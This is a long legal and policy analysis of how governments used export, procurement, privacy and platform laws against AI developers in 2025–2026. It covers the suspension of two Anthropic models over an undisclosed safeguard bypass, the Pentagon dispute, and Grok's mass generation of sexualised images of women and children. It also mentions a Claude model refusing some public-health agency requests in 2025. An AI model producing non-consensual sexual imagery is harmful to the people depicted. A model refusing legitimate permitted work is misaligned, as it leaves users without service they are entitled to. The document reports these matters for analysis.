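The export regulations briefly contained a control written for AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry to the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish their weights.

The control applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach that threshold. On the same assumption, the threshold is about 25 times the computing that DeepSeek used to train V3. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published ones, they note, even if their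 training exceeded the threshold.

This rule fitted export law much better than the June letter did. Weights are a file that someone can copy, steal or send abroad, so transferring them resembles an ordinary export. The threshold was public and applied to every company. The rule also exempted weaker closed models if a comparable model was already freely available, which addressed Anthropic's later complaint.

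But the rule would not have taken Fable 5 away from the public, because users do not receive the weights. It even let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export weights without applying for a licence if they met security conditions, except to countries under a US arms embargo. Its main use would have been to keep hostile actors from getting the weights.

The entry for model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, although Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both describe the Trump administration as having rescinded the rule soon after taking office. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed most of it in November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it confirmed that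 it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster lists the entry for weights among the parts removed.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled it would also seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform.

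Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US economic sanctions. The sanctions law reaches some things that export law may not, and the Treasury has used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But it does not allow controls on "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion said that Fable 5 and its answers were such materials. If a court had agreed, it would have been much harder for a future government to switch from export law to sanctions law.

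No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Federal courts normally decline to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone. They sometimes make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to recur, but Legion did not ask for one. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

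### Was the order a good safety measure?

Lutnick's letter removed two models from the market in one evening, whereas the Italian privacy regulator took ten days to act against ChatGPT and a product liability case can last for years. An export order can be enforced against a model that runs only on computers its developer chooses, because the developer can switch it off. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and this objection is much stronger for models whose weights have been published. Lutnick could not withdraw the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

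Part of the protection was accidental. The order applied to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal who knew about the bypass would have kept access to Fable 5. A safety regulator would be unlikely to choose citizenship as the test for who may use a dangerous tool, but the department had to use that test because its power depended on there being an export.

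The order also took a useful tool from people defending computer systems. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 so that they could find and repair flaws. They lost it because of a weakness in the safeguards Anthropic had built for Fable 5, unless the reported worry about China was the real reason. Partners outside the United States still had to wait for access after 26 June.

Secrecy made the problem harder to fix. The letter did not specify the government's concern, and Anthropic said on the first day that officials had given it only verbal evidence. There are good reasons not to publish a working bypass, but the department could have told Anthropic privately what it had to repair and told the public what level of danger justified a ban. Without that information, other developers could not check whether their own models were at risk of a ban.

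Tech Policy Press describes two possible standards. Under one, the government asks whether a model adds to what an enemy can already do with other tools. Under the other, it acts whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its users $1 billion, and an attack using the bypass would do $50 billion of damage. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 2 percentage points. If attackers could get the same help from another model, the reduction would be close to zero. The second standard does not take these alternatives into account, but it is easier to apply because officials do not have to know what other models can do.

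Anthropic was the only company to receive such an order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the department had singled out its models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. On 26 June, however, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. That weakens the suspicion that the government was targeting Anthropic, but OpenAI received a request before a launch, while Anthropic was ordered to withdraw a product already in use.

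The lack of interagency review mattered because BIS does not specialise in testing models. Kessler told Congress that the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to CAISI, and was not "based on a phone call". The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they did not have to approve the letter. If they had reviewed it, they might have noticed that it would cut off allies. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

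The order's treatment of foreign staff was probably its worst feature for safety. Rozenshtein warned that it could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted these employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. For the last four days of the order, a Canadian engineer could work on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but Anthropic still needed a licence before that engineer could work on the model whose safeguards had failed.

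Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests for help with code. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. It had already worked with officials on testing for almost two years, so not all of these changes were due to the export order. Still, officials got specific changes within three weeks, which is faster than most regulators manage.

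### The case for the order

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out how an export lawyer might defend the suspension. The lawyer might argue that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and that a model that can help with both defence and attack is the sort of thing they are for. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock the model's hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. A wrongful suspension can end within weeks, as this one did, but nobody can take back an attack method once a foreign intelligence service has learned it.

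Tech Policy Press similarly argues that if officials wait for proof that a model offers something new, it may be too late to act. Officials also had some reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement, since the company had changed its mind about public release in under three months. If Sacks's account is accurate, they tried asking before they used export law.

Defenders can also say that the government had no better law available. Congress had not given any official the power to block a dangerous model, and the early testing President Trump had arranged by executive order on 2 June was voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A voluntary scheme may work better when companies know that officials can act if they refuse.

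These arguments justify a short emergency suspension more easily than they justify the letter Lutnick sent. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. A government that withdraws a model whenever someone finds a bypass would therefore eventually withdraw every model. It needs a way to distinguish serious bypasses from trivial ones.

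Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. The department could have created part of such a process without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model too dangerous to export freely. Such a control would still have faced the legal doubts about remote access, but every developer could have tested its models against it before launch.

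## What stops officials from stretching a law further?

Nobody knows whether the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have survived a challenge in court. American judges have several ways to stop officials who exceed the powers a statute gives them, and the Supreme Court has strengthened some of these checks since 2022. They work least well in national security cases, where the government has made its boldest uses of old law against AI developers.

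### Loper Bright and the end of deference

For forty years American courts followed a rule that helped agencies stretch their statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if the judge preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. In that case, fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the government observers they had to carry on their boats. The statute let officials require observers but did not clearly settle who paid.

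Agencies still have some room to interpret statutes, because Congress can leave a choice to them and judges may give weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently since the statute was new. The emphasis on consistency would have weakened the Commerce Department's position in June 2026, because its own office had long advised that using software remotely was not an export.

But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how courts review agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that review. A company that challenges one usually has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or acted far outside their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

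### West Virginia v. EPA and major questions

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authority from Congress. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. The Environmental Protection Agency had set emission limits in 2015 that would have pushed power companies to replace coal with gas, wind and solar. The Court pointed out that the agency had never used the provision it relied on in this way, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme, and that running an electricity grid was outside the agency's expertise.

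All three points would count against a federal licensing scheme for AI built on, say, the health department's power over dangerous germs, but they count less against a letter to one company about two models. The Court has never said how large a question must be to count as major, so officials who deal with one company at a time may avoid the major questions doctrine, even if their letters together amount to a licensing policy.

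### What the tariff case decided

The Supreme Court applied similar limits to emergency trade powers in February 2026. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate … importation" in an emergency. He cited drug trafficking and trade deficits as the emergencies. Small businesses and several states sued, and six justices ruled against him in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

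According to the law firm Venable (2026), all six justices accepted that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and still applies when tariffs affect foreign affairs (quoted in Reason, 2026). Those passages had only three votes, so they do not bind lower courts.

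The binding part of the tariff ruling would do little to help an AI company challenging an export ban, because it concerns taxes, and forbidding an export is an ordinary way to regulate exports. The company would need the part about the major questions doctrine, and the votes for that are uncertain. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, had argued in 2025 that the doctrine does not belong in national security and foreign policy. The three justices who agreed with Roberts only on the ordinary reading of the statute have opposed the doctrine in other cases.

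### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment could limit officials even where Congress has given them clear authority. In the early 1990s, the US government controlled strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed that source code is speech, because programmers read it to learn each other's ideas. They struck down the licensing rules for giving officials almost unlimited discretion without prompt review by a court.

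The full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that ruling. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. That April, a different appeals court decided *Junger v. Daley* in favour of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Like the first court, it held that source code is protected, but it sent the case back for a judge to consider the new rules and accepted that national security could outweigh the professor's interest. Earlier, in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge had let the government block the export of a disk even though the same code was already available abroad in a printed book.

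These cases, often summed up as "code is speech", give only modest support to a developer who wants to publish model weights. Nobody writes the weights line by line, and a programmer cannot read them to learn how the model works. In that respect they resemble the object code a computer runs more than the source code Bernstein wrote. But researchers do study published weights to find out what a model has learned, and much scientific data is also a list of numbers that no person composed. The courts have not settled whether weights count as speech.

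Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea in it. An official could make the same argument about weights that help people break into computers. The First Amendment therefore seems more likely to impose conditions on a licensing scheme, such as clear criteria and quick decisions, than to forbid one. Lutnick's letter, which gave no reasons, would have been vulnerable to Bernstein's arguments.

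### The 2023 order to report safety tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a milder use of national security law. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs, how they protected model weights, and the results of tests that tried to make the models misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold could have covered the sort of virus model that privacy law does not cover.

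The 2023 order's reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute. Bullock and colleagues traced the requirement to section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey industries that the military depends on, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Those surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

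Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups objected that the Act was about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak. They took the departure from past practice more seriously, noting that President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 against using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime.

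The order would probably have survived a lawsuit. Section 705 gives the President discretion over what information is necessary, and courts must respect that discretion under *Loper Bright*. A reporting duty for a handful of companies is also hard to call a major question. But the section only authorizes collecting information, so a company with alarming results could still have released its model, and officials would have needed another law to block the release.

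The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024, and its export control office proposed a permanent rule that September but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so no court had to decide whether existing law allowed the reporting duty. He could end the duty without Congress because Congress had never enacted it.

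President Biden used the Defense Production Act to learn about the dangers of AI models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply a model without the restrictions the company thought necessary for safety.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the one on lethal autonomous warfare, because it said Claude was not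 reliable enough, and the one on mass surveillance of Americans, because it said existing law had not anticipated what AI could do there.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

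Congress wrote both statutes to guard against sabotage. The older one, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, arose from a concern in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lists similar acts but covers "any person" who might commit them.

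Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, as the statutes required, and the courts disagreed.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No | Yes |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

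In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation, the same official had emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

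Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that they had not considered less drastic measures, which section 3252 requires them to do. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the law did not let it order other companies to cut ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

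In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered only the 2018 Act. It split two to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, sets out the reasoning. The Act covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, the Act can apply to a company with no hostile purpose, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

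Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the Act was about deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the majority's reading would make a threat of any contractor that enforced limits the Pentagon found unreasonable. Her argument seems better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts usually read a general word in light of the specific words before it. The majority's best support is the phrase "any person", which is broader than "adversary" in section 3252 and may explain part of the disagreement with Lin.

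The appeals court and Lin disagreed over free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms, Not Its Speech* (2026) summarises the appeals court's view in its title. Lin had evidence against that view in the memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

The ruling also shows that *Loper Bright* can do little by itself, because a judge who owes an agency no deference on the meaning of a statute may still adopt the agency's broad reading. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.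 United States Department of War* listed it as still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why companies rarely test these limits

Anthropic sued over the designation but complied with the export order three months later. The difference makes commercial sense. Suppose an unlawful order costs a company $50 million a day. If the company negotiates and officials lift the order after 18 days, as they did in June, it loses $900 million. If it sues and wins after 177 days, the time between the Pentagon's designation and Lin's final ruling, it loses almost $8.9 billion. It normally cannot recover either loss from the government. Unless a judge suspends the order at the start,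 even a company that is certain to win in court loses less by negotiating.

Judges can suspend an order, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Statutes can also make it harder to challenge a decision in court. Lawfare explains that section 3252 appears to bar lawsuits once the government limits what it discloses about a decision, although Lawfare found several ways Anthropic could get around this.

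Sometimes a company does not want to sue because the government is offering it something. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia's agreement to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China was open to challenge on both grounds, but Nvidia wanted to sell the chips.

Officials can also end a case by withdrawing the order or changing the rule, as they did with Fable 5 and with encryption. This helps the people the order affected but leaves the next official free to try the same thing. Settlements have a similar effect. No judge reviewed the conditions Anthropic accepted in June, which included duties that no statute imposed. Settlements between private parties, like the one in *Garcia*, also leave no precedent.

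### The case for leaving officials room

Defenders of broad national security powers can accept all this and still think the courts should not intervene. Officials may know things about an enemy that they can't reveal in court, and they may have to act before they can prove a danger. People may die if a judge wrongly blocks an order, which is worse than a company losing money because a judge wrongly upheld one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

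Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He agrees that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but a developer can train a model to refuse requests, so the concern has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

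This argument strongly supports letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, which nobody in the case disputed. It gives much less support to banning contractors' unrelated business, or to reading the 2018 Act to treat openly stated contract terms as a form of manipulation. Officials may know more than judges about a threat, but they have no special knowledge of what Congress meant by the wording of the Act.

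Courts can act quickly. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Judges can also examine secret evidence in private. A reasonable compromise would let an emergency order take effect at once but require officials to justify it to a judge within weeks.

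Giving officials more room to stretch a law may also make AI companies less open about safety. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A developer that doubts its model is fit for a weapon would then have a reason not to say so.

### How European courts check a regulator

European courts generally review regulators more strictly in ordinary cases. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that national courts must fully review the binding decisions of data protection authorities, on the facts as well as the law. Courts also require measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim and no broader than necessary. A worldwide ban on a chatbot over one repairable flaw would have trouble meeting that requirement.

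Security gives governments more room in Europe as well, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But courts can still review officials' decisions. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an EU order freezing the assets of a man suspected of financing terrorism, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the mistake.

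Delay is a problem in Europe too. The Rome court ruled for OpenAI 16 months after the Garante's decision, whereas negotiation had brought ChatGPT back to Italy in about four weeks.

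## How did different laws perform against the same harm, AI-made sexual images?

In January 2026, regulators on three continents faced the same AI problem, which allows a more direct comparison of laws than the cases so far. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was undressing people in photographs, including children, at the request of users of his social network, X.

### How many images Grok made

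Grok had an account on X, where users could ask it to alter photos that other people had posted. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that from late December 2025, users flooded Grok with requests to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results in public, so the victims' friends and colleagues could see them and researchers could count them.

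Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of everything it posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a wider definition that included men and children, and estimated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted review classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

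CCDH estimated that 23,338 of these images showed children. That estimate corresponds to only about 101 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The larger figure, 3 million images, may include some of willing adults. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts and could not tell who had consented. Many of the images may also show people in swimwear or underwear. In a separate study of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok by the research group AI Forensics, cited by Computer Weekly, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Such an image can humiliate someone without meeting the legal definition of an intimate image, and this affects which laws apply.

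X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks a few days later. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted sexualised images of celebrities.

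### Who acted, and when

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, when CCDH's 11 days began.

| Law and enforcer | Trigger | Days to first action | Order or demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French criminal law (Paris prosecutors) | Suspected crimes, including sharing sexual deepfakes | 4 (added to an existing inquiry) | Search of X's Paris offices on 3 February | No outcome reported |
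| Online Safety Act (Ofcom, UK) | Illegal content that users can encounter on a service | 7 (contact), 14 (investigation) | None | Open, narrowed in October |
| Digital Services Act (European Commission) | Risks arising from a very large platform | 10 (documents), 28 (investigation) | Order to keep documents about Grok | Undecided |
| Communications law (Indonesia and Malaysia) | Prohibited online content | 12 and 13 | Temporary blocks on Grok | Lifted by early February |
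| Californian consumer and criminal law (state attorney general) | Unlawful business practices, sexual deepfakes | 16 | Letter on 16 January demanding that xAI stop | No outcome reported |
| UK data protection law (Information Commissioner's Office) | Processing of personal data | 36 | None | No decision reported |
| GDPR (Data Protection Commission, Ireland) | Processing of personal data | 49 | None | No decision reported |

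Canada's privacy commissioner also widened an existing inquiry into X. Antitrust law and export controls played no part, because the episode involved no agreement between competitors and no controlled export.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok. The Philippines did the same in mid-January and restored access about a week later. The blocks were quick and simple, but they only restricted users inside each country. That left many victims unprotected, because someone abroad could still use Grok to undress a photo of an Indonesian woman.

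### How well each law fitted

Privacy law fitted this harm much better than it fitted ChatGPT's more general dangers, and regulators did not need to stretch it. A photo of an identifiable woman is personal data, altering it is processing, and she is the person harmed. The law does not require nudity, so it also covers a bikini edit. According to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026), the Irish inquiry covers whether X processed the data lawfully, built data protection into its design and assessed the risks in advance.

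Yet Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) told X of its inquiry only on 16 February, more than five weeks after X had begun restricting the feature. Ireland leads on X because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The delay came from the enforcer rather than the GDPR, which the Italian regulator had used in October 2025 to block Clothoff, an app that generated fake nudes.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, should have helped prevent the harm, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The reports also treated child protection mainly as a matter of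 checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photo an adult alters.

Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it in its risk assessment. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of theirs. But a duty to assess risks gives little protection if the company chooses which risks to assess and nobody objects until after people are harmed.

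The DSA is also limited in scope because it mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms, as AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin advocacy group, points out. Someone can make a fake nude of a colleague in a private chat and email it to her without posting it on a platform.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other post. But it excludes chatbots that let people talk only to the bot, do not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. Ofcom's power to act on an image could therefore depend on whether Grok made it on X or in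 its own app.

Where the Act applies, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It has used neither power in this case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one concrete result by October. X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then paused its questions about children's access to pornography so that it could finish the part about illegal content sooner.

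American officials had to combine several laws. In its letter to xAI, California relied on its general unfair competition law and on statutes covering child abuse images and sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had made it a crime to knowingly publish AI-made intimate images of a real person without consent. That offence fits a person who uploads a fake nude, but here a user requested the picture and Grok's account posted it, so it is debatable who published it.

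Victims could also sue. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January, claiming among other things that Grok was an unsafe product. Vergnolle cites a complaint in another case that alleges xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". This is a fairly strong design defect argument because claimants can point to other companies' image tools that refuse such requests.

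Two rules written for this harm had already been passed but did not yet apply when the scandal broke. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but that requirement took effect only in May 2026. Britain's Parliament had passed a law in 2025 making it an offence to create such images, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force.

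### Did any of these laws make X change Grok?

X's first restriction came before Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, before California acted and before Ofcom or the Commission opened a formal investigation, so those actions cannot explain it. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom first contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January for a response. The restriction came just after that contact, so Ofcom's deadline may have prompted it. Public outrage would explain the timing equally well, and the French inquiry, which had already begun, is another possible cause.

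X made its second round of changes after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, so the blocks may have contributed. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. By X's account, then, national laws determined where the restriction applied, even before anyone had enforced those laws, and countries without such a law got less protection.

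So many authorities acted in the same two weeks that nobody can work out how much each contributed. That would require several similar episodes in which different laws were used, or one country that took no action against X while everything else stayed the same.

The speeds in the table are also a poor guide to how these laws would deal with other AI risks. Almost everyone agreed that Grok's images of children were unacceptable, the victims were identifiable, the evidence was public, and X could change the system within days. A model that secretly helps one user with a pathogen has none of the features that made it easy for officials to notice the problem and act.

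### Copyright notices and Denmark's likeness bill

Copyright law offers victims a faster remedy than most of the laws in the table. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can notify a website that someone has posted an infringing copy. The site must remove the copy promptly or risk losing its protection from damages. An altered photo usually copies much of the original, so the owner of the original can send a notice about the altered version.

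In a study published in 2024, researchers led by the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X from their own accounts, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The copyright claims were not obviously stronger, but ignoring them could have cost X money, while the nudity reports relied only on X's own policy.

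Whether a victim can use copyright to remove an image depends on who took the original photograph. A woman normally owns the copyright in her selfie, but the copyright in a portrait or holiday snap belongs to the photographer or friend who took it. If a former partner took the original picture and also posted the altered one, he may own the only copyright that could be used to remove it. A model that generates a fake nude from scratch might not copy any particular photo. Takedown notices also deal with one post at a time and put no duty on the company whose model made the image. The victim has to give her name and contact details, which the site may pass on to the person who posted the image.

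In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would avoid the ownership problem. It would amend the Copyright Act to let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without their consent. As drafted, the right would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. A woman could use it no matter who took the original photo. It would also cover bikini edits, because she would not have to show that the image was sexual.

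The Danish right would still apply only after publication, so it would not cover an image that someone makes and keeps, or uses for blackmail. The victim would also have to find each image and assert her right, and a site outside Europe might ignore her. By putting the right in copyright law, Denmark would treat a sexual violation partly as the unauthorised use of something the victim owns. That is an odd description of the harm, but platforms already have staff and software for handling copyright complaints.

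### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU's new ban, written specifically for this harm, covers the tool as well as the image. The European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reports that national governments added the ban to their position in March after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, 338 days after CCDH's count began. Legislators passed it before the Commission or Ofcom had decided a case under existing law, although they were lucky to have a suitable bill already under way.

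The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban binds two groups:

- **Providers**, the companies that put AI systems on the market. They break the ban if their system is intended to make such material. They also break it if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification, and they lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.
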